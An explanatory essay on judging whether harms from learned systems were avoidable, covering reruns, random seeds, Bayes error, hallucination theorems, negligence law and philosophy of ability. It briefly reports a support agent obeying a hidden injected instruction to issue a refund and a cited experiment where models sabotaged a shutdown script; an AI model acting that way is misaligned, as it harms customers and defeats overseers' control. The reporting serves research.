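# Telling unavoidable failures from culpable ones when a learned system causes harm

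## What it means to ask whether a model could have done better

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The term covers the trained model and the prompts, tools and safeguards that a developer puts around it. Learned systems now give medical advice and drive cars, and some of their errors hurt people. When that happens, lawyers, engineers and philosophers ask whether the system could have done better, because the answer affects who should pay for the harm and what should change. Courts have asked a similar question about human conduct for centuries, but it is new for trained models, and the word "could" has several meanings.

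In an invented case, a health chatbot tells a user with a swollen leg and breathlessness to rest and wait. A blood clot then badly injures the user. The product has 40,000 such conversations a year.

### Three questions in one

Someone who says that the chatbot could have done better may be asking any of these:

- Could this model have answered well, given the same message from the user?
- Could another model, available at the time, have answered well?
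- Could the developer have prevented the answer, whether by choosing another model, changing the instructions, adding a safeguard or keeping the product off the market?

Whether this model could have answered well, whether another model could have, and whether the developer could have prevented the bad answer are questions that can have different answers. Suppose that engineers put the user's message to the same model 1,000 more times, and it recommends emergency care 999 times. This model clearly could have answered well. But one bad answer in 1,000 means about 40 a year across 40,000 conversations, and the repeated runs don't show whether the developer could have stopped those, for instance with a separate check on outgoing messages. Suppose instead that the model gives the bad advice every time while a rival product gives good advice. In that case another model could have answered well,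 but this one could not. Or suppose that every model on the market fails on this message. The developer might still have prevented the bad answer with a few lines of ordinary code that display an emergency number whenever a user mentions both symptoms.

An experiment on telephone triage, in which a nurse decides from a short call how urgently a patient needs care, measured the same gap. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, ran GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, ten times on each of 50 written cases. Without clinical guidelines, the model chose the right level of urgency on all ten runs in 28 cases and on none of the ten in 12 cases. They then put the same model inside a program that made it pick one of the guidelines nurses use and answer that guideline's questions yes or no, and a fixed rule turned the answers into a recommendation. With the program, 47 cases came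 out right every time and none came out wrong every time, so at least nine of the 12 cases the model had always got wrong must have become reliably correct. Anyone who had tested only the bare model would have concluded that it could not do better on those cases, although a developer could have improved its results by building the surrounding program.

The result proves that the answers can differ, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do. Most of the bare model's errors sent patients to more urgent care than they needed, the opposite of the hypothetical chatbot's error. Each test case was also built around a question in the same guidelines that the program used. On two outside sets of cases, the program's accuracy fell to 41 and 58 per cent, partly because those cases left out details that the guidelines require.

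### How a trained model produces an answer

A language model, the kind of model inside a chatbot, is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, software feeds the model stretches of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After a very large number of these steps, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on narrower material, such as examples of good medical advice.

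The training seed is a random number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. A new seed gives a different model, even if nothing else changes. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Models of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The seed has a similar effect in fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) fine-tuned an older model, RoBERTa-large, with five different seeds. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the five versions averaged 85 per cent correct and barely differed in overall score, yet any two of them disagreed on about one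 question in 20.

Both experiments used models far smaller than those in current products. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained with different seeds grow more alike again late in training, while the smallest never do. Today's models may well disagree less, though nothing in these results suggests that the disagreement vanishes. In the invented case, two versions of the chatbot with the same test score might therefore have given the user different advice. Retraining with a new seed gives evidence about what a different model would have done, so it does not show what this one could do.

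After training, the weights stay fixed, but chance still affects each reply. The model takes in the conversation so far and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The sampling seed is the random number that determines these draws. A single draw can greatly affect the rest of the reply. If the model puts most of the probability on "call" and a little on "rest", the software will occasionally draw "rest", and the words after it will tend to follow from that choice. A rerun means running the same finished system again on the same input with a new sampling seed.

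Developers can remove the randomness in choosing tokens by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Identical requests may still get different replies. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent an open model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies differed because the server processes requests from many users in batches, whose size varies with traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When He rewrote the computations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000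 replies were identical.

The Feynman texts diverged over a harmless phrase, but other reruns differ in substance. In an experiment from *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, was asked five times on the same day, with the same prompt, whether the documents for a medical device met a testing requirement. It answered yes once, no once, and three times that it could not determine the answer. The invented user might also have received different advice a minute later.

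Besides rerunning a system, a tester can perform an ablation, which removes or restores one part of the system to see whether the error disappears. In the triage experiment, the complete program reached 95 per cent accuracy on the full set of 566 cases. When Janiszewski and colleagues removed the question-by-question procedure and just gave the model the chosen guideline to read, accuracy fell to 90 per cent. With no guideline, it was 47 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the guideline, and a smaller part from the procedure. With the chatbot, a tester might delete one of the developer's instructions, or switch a disabled safeguard back on, and see whether it still gives the advice to rest and wait.

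### Negligence and strict liability

In common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, a person injured by accident usually sues in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sets out four things the claimant must prove are more likely than not. The chatbot's developer must have owed the user a duty of care. The developer must have breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care in designing, testing, releasing or maintaining the product. The breach must have caused the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it (but-for causation) and was not too remote or unforeseeable a result. The user must also have suffered damage of a kind the law recognises, which includes bodily injury. But-for causation in this case requires both that more care would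 have changed the chatbot's answer and that a better answer would have brought treatment in time.

Reasonable care is an objective standard. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, so the defendant's best effort may fall short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts the leading case, in which an English farmer's hayrick was at risk of catching fire by itself. His attempt to reduce the risk made it worse, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but still held him liable. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that a clumsy man's defects might count in his favour "in the courts of heaven", but that his slips trouble his neighbours just as much as careless ones. A person can therefore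 be negligent without having been able to do better, so the legal question differs from the technical question of what a model was able to do.

Wagner (2012), in *Strict Liability*, defines strict liability as liability for injury or damage without intention or negligence. In many legal systems it applies to whoever creates or controls a particular source of danger, such as a railway or a nuclear plant. If harm occurs although everyone took due care, the injured person bears the loss under negligence, but the party responsible for the danger pays under strict liability. If strict liability applied to the health chatbot, the user would still have to show that the chatbot's advice led to the injury, but not that the developer should have done anything differently.

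### Fault in people and fault in models

Both kinds of liability fall on people and firms. The philosophical reason is that blame requires a faulty act by an agent who can answer for it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) repeat a comparison that their co-author, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, first made in 1996: blaming a computer is like blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but has no intentions. They warn that talk of inevitable statistical error can also leave nobody to answer for the harm. Even where chance plays a part, a developer has often made a decision. Cooper and colleagues count choosing a random seed among the development steps from which harm can originate.

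Courts and legislators have taken a similar view. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline whose chatbot had given a customer wrong information argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. In California, a provision in force since 1 January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*). They may still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. A Californian court can therefore consider a test of what the model could have done, but only as evidence about the conduct of a person or a firm.

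Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, also ask the question about the model itself. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes that they use the law's reasonable person as a target for how models behave. Rane argues that the usual measurements count mistakes but neglect what kind they are, and that it matters a good deal whether a human could understand a mistake and work around it. Two chatbots with equal error rates may differ greatly in this respect if one fails on vague messages and the other on plain descriptions of an emergency. Rane also holds that knowing models behave erratically does not excuse developers for the harm those models go on to cause.

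Her proposal need not conflict with the view that a computer cannot bear blame, because calling a model's error culpable in this setting is a diagnosis. An engineer who learns that the chatbot's model can recognise the emergency will look for the instruction or trained habit that got in the way. If the model cannot recognise it, the remedy is different training, another model or a safeguard outside the model.

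### The main positions

People disagree about how to test whether a failure was avoidable. Some hold that part of the error is irreducible because the input lacks information any predictor would need, and that nobody is at fault for that part. Some testers rerun the model, and if it answers well on most new draws, they conclude that it was able to answer well when it did the harm. Others use ablation, and conclude that the model had the ability all along if removing or restoring one part of the system makes the error disappear. Others call a failure avoidable if a different model available at the time, or a careful nurse or doctor reading the same message, would not have made the error.

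The remaining positions concern the developer. Some lawyers emphasize foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable developer would have expected this kind of harm given what could be known at the time. Others think culpability depends on whether the developer took reasonable precautions. Supporters of strict liability think the developer should pay for the injury even if no one could have avoided it.

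## The view that some errors cannot be avoided

People who hold that some errors are irreducible, and so nobody's fault, can prove part of their case with arithmetic.

### Two patients with the same record

Suppose two patients send the health chatbot the same message, and their medical records match in every entry. One has a blood clot and the other has a pulled muscle. A program that sees only the message and the record cannot tell them apart. If it gives both patients the same answer, it is wrong about one of them, and choosing at random still gets one of the two wrong on average. A larger model or a more careful programmer would do no better.

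Statisticians call the error that remains for the best possible predictor irreducible error, or Bayes error. Write x for everything the system receives about a case and y for the true answer. For each x, the best predictor picks the answer that is most probable given x, and it is wrong in the remaining cases. Its error rate is therefore

R* = E[1 − max P(y | x)]

where P(y | x) is the share of cases with input x in which the true answer is y, the maximum is over the possible answers, and E means the average over all the cases the system meets.

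In an invented example, 1,000 patients have record A and 1,000 have record B. Of those with record A, 30 have a clot, and of those with record B, 400 do. The best predictor answers "no clot" for everyone and is wrong 430 times, an error rate of 21.5 per cent. Blaming a developer for those 430 errors as errors of prediction would demand accuracy that no developer could achieve with these records.

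However, the floor depends on what somebody decided to include in the records. Suppose that the chatbot also asks whether the patient has had surgery in the past month. Of the 1,000 patients with record B, 420 say yes, and 380 of them have a clot. The other 580 say no, and 20 of them have a clot. The best predictor now answers "clot" for the 420 and "no clot" for the 580, which reduces the errors in this group from 400 to 60. The overall error rate falls to 4.5 per cent. An extra input can never raise the floor, because the best predictor does not have to use it.

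So 340 errors were irreducible given the first set of inputs, yet the developer could have avoided them by adding a question. Whether leaving it out was a fault depends on how hard the information would have been to get. Asking a question takes seconds, while a scan takes money and time, and there may be no input that reveals whether a clot will break loose tomorrow. In the triage experiment, missing details helped to lower the program's accuracy on outside cases, but a live service could have asked the caller for them.

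The formula also counts all errors alike, so the minimum number of errors it gives is not a minimum number of injuries. If the developer treats a missed clot as 50 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, the chatbot should send in anyone whose chance of a clot is above one in 51, or about 2 per cent, which includes everyone with record A. On the original records, this policy makes 1,570 errors instead of 430, but it misses no clots.

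Nobody observes P(y | x) directly outside invented examples. Real records nearly all have different inputs, so an analyst has to estimate the lowest achievable error rate. A system's own error rate is poor evidence of that minimum. If another system reliably makes fewer errors on the same inputs, the first had not reached the minimum.

### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

Language models also make errors about settled facts. Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that under certain conditions a model must hallucinate at a minimum rate, even if its training text contains no errors. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which a reader can't work out from any rule. It assumes that each document contains at most one such fact and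 that the model writes without a prompt.

1. The training text leaves out many true facts. To estimate how many, count those that appear exactly once. If half of the lunch reports in the training text appear only once, about half of new lunch reports will state something that the text does not contain. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.
2. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, pushes a model towards calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability make up, on average, that same share of real text. A model that only repeated lunch reports from its training text would produce them too often, so a calibrated model must also produce new ones, about half the time in this example.
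3. Nothing in the training text separates the true new reports from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones.
4. Nearly all the new reports that the model produces are therefore false, and it hallucinates on about half of its lunch reports.

In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent over the possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

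Here n is the number of training documents, and the last two terms are tiny for large training sets and facts of this kind. The theorem also assumes regularity, meaning that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala conclude that even an ideal, superintelligent model would hallucinate if it were built only to predict text.

They also warn against reading the result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. The argument sets no minimum hallucination rate for facts that tend to appear several times in the training text, such as the titles of published articles, or for facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Medical texts repeat many times that a swollen leg with breathlessness may mean a clot, so the theorem would not help the chatbot's developer. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a statement counts as a fact in the theorem's framework only if it belongs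 to the distribution of documents that the training text comes from. For a model trained on Wikipedia, even a true statement is a hallucination if it is absent from Wikipedia.

### The 2025 theorem, with prompts and "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to prompts and may answer "I don't know". They compare writing a response with an easier task, judging whether a given response is valid. Their imaginary test for this task consists half of valid responses and half of errors picked at random. Any base model, meaning a model that has had only pretraining, can take the test. It counts a response as valid if it gives that response a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that

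error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test misjudged) − (valid responses ÷ possible errors) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration, as the gap between the total probability that the model and the training text give to responses above the threshold. With prompts, the ratio in the middle uses the largest number of valid responses for any prompt and the smallest number of errors.

The proof deals with two kinds of misjudgement. If the model misclassifies an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above the threshold and will sometimes write it. If it misclassifies valid responses as errors, it gives each of them a probability at or below the threshold. A calibrated model has to give responses at or below the threshold as much total probability as the training text does. Valid responses can account for only a small part of that total, because they are few and each has a low probability, so the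 rest goes to errors.

Birthdays show how large the effect can be, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove with 99 per cent probability that

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the N training examples that give the answer to a question found nowhere else in the data, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a billion examples, perfect calibration and s at 20 per cent, the floor is about 19 per cent. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate comes close to this bound, so nobody could prove a much higher floor under the same assumptions.

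A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, because that reply counts as valid. A more useful model could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and decline everything else. Neither model contradicts the theorem, because both are badly calibrated to ordinary text, in which people who write about a birthday usually state it. Their δ is therefore large, and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Companies train their products further after pretraining and can use that stage to teach a model to decline.

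Released language models have often guessed instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an earlier-generation model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. They blame the way developers test models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for declining. On this account, the model lacked the information to answer correctly, but it guessed instead of declining because of decisions about grading and training.

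### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures how models respond when they lack the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields that include health and law. The model has no search engine or other tools. Its instructions are to answer only if confident, and they add that declining is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. The firm calculates

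hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This figure leaves out every question the model got right, including by a lucky guess, so it is not the share of all replies that are wrong.

Recent results differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers the version of the test introduced in October 2026, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to about 4 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly. In September, before that version came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 51 per cent.

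A model that doesn't know an answer need not state a falsehood, and developers can change how often it does. The rate for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 92 per cent, and Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra achieved its lower rate without losing accuracy. Google's rate fell even further, to 4 per cent from the 88 per cent that The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave for that earlier model. The two Google figures, like those for Argon and Astra, come from different versions of the test, and version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. But the rate already excludes questions that a model gets right, so dropping easy ones is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

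The gap between Argon and Astra still does not measure how many of Astra's errors were somebody's fault. The rate counts a wild guess the same as a confidently held mistake, which a model may have learned from its training text. The two models' rates also cover different questions, because a model that answers more questions correctly is left with the harder ones.

Declining to answer has disadvantages too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 79 per cent, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21 per cent it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of only 8 per cent, but few people would prefer it as a source of facts. A model that declined every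 question would have a hallucination rate of zero and be useless. Jackson and colleagues admit that its net score, also zero, would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

How cautious a model should be depends on how much harm its errors do. If it withholds answers that have a 70 per cent chance of being right, its users lose seven right answers for every three wrong ones they are spared. That may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for questions about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question include a confidence threshold t, with one point for a right answer, none for declining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 per cent the penalty is nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90 per cent. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the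 harm an error is likely to do, which varies with the product and its users, so somebody has to choose the threshold.

The health chatbot could ask another question, or decline to name a cause and still tell the user to call an ambulance. Either would be better than just saying "I don't know", which might leave the user waiting at home.

### Inevitability as an excuse

Cooper and colleagues begin their warning against talk of inevitable error with Nissenbaum's 1996 complaint that programmers described "bugs" as natural hazards of any large piece of software. What people accept as inevitable changes over time, and better tools can make a bug once considered unavoidable look like careless work. Developers of learned systems can make the same excuse by calling errors statistically inevitable.

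Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is 94 per cent accurate in both testing and use. It gets 600 of every 10,000 cases wrong, and for each of those its developers can reply that the system is performing as expected. Cooper and colleagues answer that the error margin results from human decisions about the data, the type of model and the level of accuracy at which to release it. Developers can also switch between excuses. If a patient does not accept that a good average justifies a missed tumour, the developers can call the miss a bug, and if the patient rejects that too, they can say that the system met its specification.

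Cooper and colleagues grant that some errors of learned systems are more plausibly inherent than software bugs were in 1996. But they point to fairness research, where computer scientists could have accepted discrimination as the natural result of biased data and instead developed training methods to reduce it.

The best reply is that a statement can be true even when a developer uses it as an excuse. If two moles look identical in every photograph the detector receives and only one is cancerous, even a carefully built detector could not get both right. Blaming developers equally for all errors would also weaken their reason to remove the avoidable ones. But the reply succeeds only with evidence about the particular system. The 94 per cent figure does not provide that evidence, because it measures how often the detector errs, not how many of those errors were unavoidable. The developer would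 need to show that the detector came close to the best accuracy possible from its photographs. Even that would not be enough if a second photograph would have settled the doubtful cases, or if the detector could have referred them to a dermatologist.

Some errors will pass all of these tests and still injure the patient. For harms with no identifiable fault, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever was best placed to prevent them.

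## Rerunning the same model with new random seeds

A tester can get some evidence about whether a particular bad answer was avoidable by rerunning the system many times and counting how often the mistake recurs. The minimum error rate for the task is not enough to settle this.

### The procedure

For the invented chatbot that told its user to rest and wait, the tester would:

1. Restore the system as it was, with the same weights, instructions, safeguards and temperature, and the same earlier messages. If the chatbot searched the web, the tester supplies the pages it found that day.
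2. Define a failure before reading any new replies, for example as any reply that does not send the user to emergency care.
3. Draw a large number of replies, each with a new sampling seed.
4. Count the failures.

Suppose that 12 of 200 reruns give unsafe advice, a failure rate of 6 per cent. Another 200 would probably give a slightly different number, so the tester should also report a range. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

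(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of reruns, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Here it runs from 3.5 to 10.2 per cent. A tester who always calculates the range this way will capture the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. The reply that hurt the user does not belong in the count, because the tester chose this conversation for its bad outcome.

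If none of n reruns fails, the true failure rate q may still be above zero. The chance of n good replies in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, and for small q this falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Two hundred reruns without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, and it would take about 3,000 to lower that limit to one in 1,000. A clean result after a real failure should also make the tester suspicious, since the restored system may lack whatever caused the error.

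Many learned systems now work as agents, taking a series of steps such as searching a database or sending a payment, so the tester has to choose which step to restart from. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it, pays the money and writes a polite confirmation. For each step, Shah's software keeps everything before it fixed, draws that step again and lets the agent finish. Redrawing an early step also redraws all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome by more than sampling error. On an artificial three-step process with a known cause, this rule found the right step.

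Agents often repeat their failures. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had agents built on small models do clerical work for a simulated online shop. They repeated the tasks behind 124 failed runs and classed 78 of the failures as systematic, meaning at least two failures in three attempts. For each of these, they restarted the run five times from the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund, and had the agent repeat that action before continuing. In the 62 cases they kept, the agent succeeded only 3.5 per cent of the time. That figure is low partly because they discarded any failure that the agent corrected in more than one of the five continuations. But they also cite a separate collection of failures, SymFail, in which plain reruns repaired only 6.9 per cent. A restart from the middle of a run preserves any earlier mistake, so it can make a failure look more persistent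 than a restart from the beginning would.

### Austin's putt and van Inwagen's replays

J. L. Austin discussed this kind of test in *Ifs and Cans* (1956), long before anyone could run it. He imagined missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He meant that he could have holed it in conditions "as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it in other conditions or if he had tried, since he had tried. He thought that further experiments might confirm that he could have holed that very putt. He argued that a belief in universal explanation, on which something must have caused the miss and so made him unable to succeed, conflicts with the traditional meaning of "can". In that traditional sense, a human ability is "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion".

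On this view, 188 good replies out of 200 are strong evidence that the chatbot's model could have given the harmed user the right advice. The harmful reply doesn't disprove that ability, just as one missed putt doesn't prove that a professional golfer can't putt.

The phrase about precise conditions is a problem, though. Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett, whose reply Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) summarises, argue that a claim about what someone could have done makes sense only across a range of similar situations, and that Austin's further experiments would take place in slightly different conditions. Language models support their argument. If the tester restores everything, including the sampling seed and the rounding, the chatbot gives the same bad advice every time, and it does better only when the seed varies. "This model could have answered well" therefore has to mean that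 it answers well under most seeds, not that it could have done so under that one.

Peter van Inwagen drew a different lesson from repetition in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). He imagined that Alice is deciding whether to lie, that nothing in the past determines her choice, and that God returns the universe to the moment before it about a thousand times. In the passage that Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes, Alice tells the truth in 493 replays and lies in 508, and anyone watching would become convinced that the next result is "a matter of chance". As Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance* sets out the argument, the share of lies settles on a fixed number as the replays add up. That number must then be the probability of a lie on each replay and on the original occasion. But an act with a fixed probability is like the toss of a weighted coin, so Alice's lie was not free.

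Most critics reply that a free act can have a definite probability. Buchak instead questions whether the share of lies would settle on a value. The law of large numbers guarantees that it would only if a lie has the same probability on every replay, which is what van Inwagen set out to prove. In the story, Alice could lie once, tell the truth nine times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times and so on, and the share would swing back and forth forever.

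Buchak's objection may work for Alice, but it doesn't help a chatbot, because the chatbot's software draws every token at random from computed probabilities, which are fixed by construction. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that believers in undetermined free choice cannot plausibly distinguish it from an openly randomised outcome. A language model's output is openly randomised, so in its case there is no distinction to draw.

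Austin and van Inwagen can both be right about a model that answers well 94 per cent of the time. The model was able to give the right advice, and chance determined whether it did so in this conversation. It would make little sense to praise the model for the 188 good replies and blame it for the 12 bad ones. But the 6 per cent failure rate results from the training, the instructions and the temperature, all of which people chose.

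A high success rate can also exaggerate ability. A model that answers yes-or-no questions at random gets about half of them right, and a chatbot that sent everybody to hospital would pass this test without recognising a clot. The tester should also rerun a message that describes a harmless problem, such as stiff legs after a long run, and check that the advice changes.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

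Reruns across many questions can show whether a model tends to repeat the same mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, over all the questions in a test:

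error-incoherence = sum of variances ÷ sum of errors

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means all its mistakes are inconsistent.

The arithmetic is simplest with squared error, one of several versions they tried. If a safe reply from the chatbot scores 1 and an unsafe one scores 0, the average over the 200 reruns is 0.94. The mean squared error is 0.06, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − 0.94)² = 0.0036, and the variance, 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0564. Variance therefore makes up 94 per cent of the error. If the chatbot had given unsafe advice on 188 of the reruns instead of 12, variance would make up only 6 per cent.

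Hägele and colleagues studied whether very capable AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which their makers have since replaced. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about AI safety. They took at least 30 samples for each question. On the science and general-knowledge tests, the worked examples in the prompt also varied between samples, so those results mix the effects of the seed and the prompt.

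Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues also found this pattern within individual questions when they compared the longer half of the responses with the shorter half, even though the two halves were about equally accurate. The tendency to reason longer about harder questions therefore probably doesn't fully explain it. Model size had a less clear effect. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

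Averaging several responses reduces variance but not bias. When o4-mini answered the science questions, averaging twice as many responses halved the variance. If the health chatbot generated three replies and used the majority answer, its failure rate would drop from 6 per cent to about 1 per cent, assuming the replies were independent. If it had been wrong 94 per cent of the time, the same vote would raise that to 99 per cent. Hägele and colleagues note that voting is impractical for an agent acting in the world because it usually can't undo a step and try again.

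In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) dispute this measure of incoherence. They ran the released code on made-up results for a three-option question. A model that was right eight times in nine scored 1.000, the maximum. A model that gave the same wrong answer eight times in nine scored 0.125, and one that spread its answers evenly scored 0.940. This happens because, when each sample is a single letter, the code takes a geometric mean that puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias almost vanishes and the variance accounts for all the remaining error, even when that error is small.

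This can also distort comparisons between models. Questions that a weak model always gets wrong add to its total error but not to its variance, which lowers its score. A stronger model gets those questions right, so its score can rise even if it changes its answers less often. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data for three model families with four other measures, such as how often two responses to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. Their objection weakens the claim about model size more than the claim about reasoning length, because accuracy hardly differed between the longer and shorter responses.

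They also argue that a coherent model can give different answers on different runs. If a prompt is ambiguous, the model may interpret it differently each time. In one experiment they cite, models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of problems, but they largely stopped once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority. A model may also be indifferent between the options. When researchers made models choose which country's citizens to save, the models appeared to have preferences, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, chose it in every comparison. Given a vaguer message about a sore leg and tiring stairs, the chatbot might give different advice on different runs because the message supports different readings, and the remedy would then be to ask the user for clarification.

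To exclude ambiguity and indifference, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times. A second model then sorted the replies into incompatible positions, meaning positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They measured the spread as

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

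where pₖ is the share of replies that take position k. H is zero if all the replies are compatible, and e to the power H gives the effective number of positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. That version had also become worse at school mathematics, so reduced ability may explain part of the difference.

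The chatbot's 188 safe and 12 unsafe replies would give an H of 0.23, well above the average for the 16 models. But 20 samples can easily miss unsafe replies this rare, because at a failure rate of 6 per cent, all 20 replies will be safe 29 per cent of the time.

### Holding the original noise fixed

Rerunning a model with a new seed does not strictly show what would have happened in the original conversation. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) introduces the problem with a death in hospital. A malpractice claim has to show that this patient would have lived if the doctors had not breached their duty, and the average result of better treatment does not prove that. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for text. An intervention changes the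 model and produces new, unrelated samples, whereas a counterfactual describes how one existing text would have differed under that change.

To answer a counterfactual question, an analyst treats the outcome as a fixed function of the known inputs and some hidden noise. The analyst estimates the noise, changes one input and recalculates the outcome with the same noise. Without a sound estimate of that noise, a supposed counterfactual is only "conditional generation with causal language attached", according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026).

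For language models, researchers usually describe the noise with a Gumbel-max model. The software gives each possible token v a random number uᵥ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest value of

ln pᵥ + uᵥ

where pᵥ is the probability that the model computed. This rule picks each token with exactly the right probability, and all the chance is in the numbers u.

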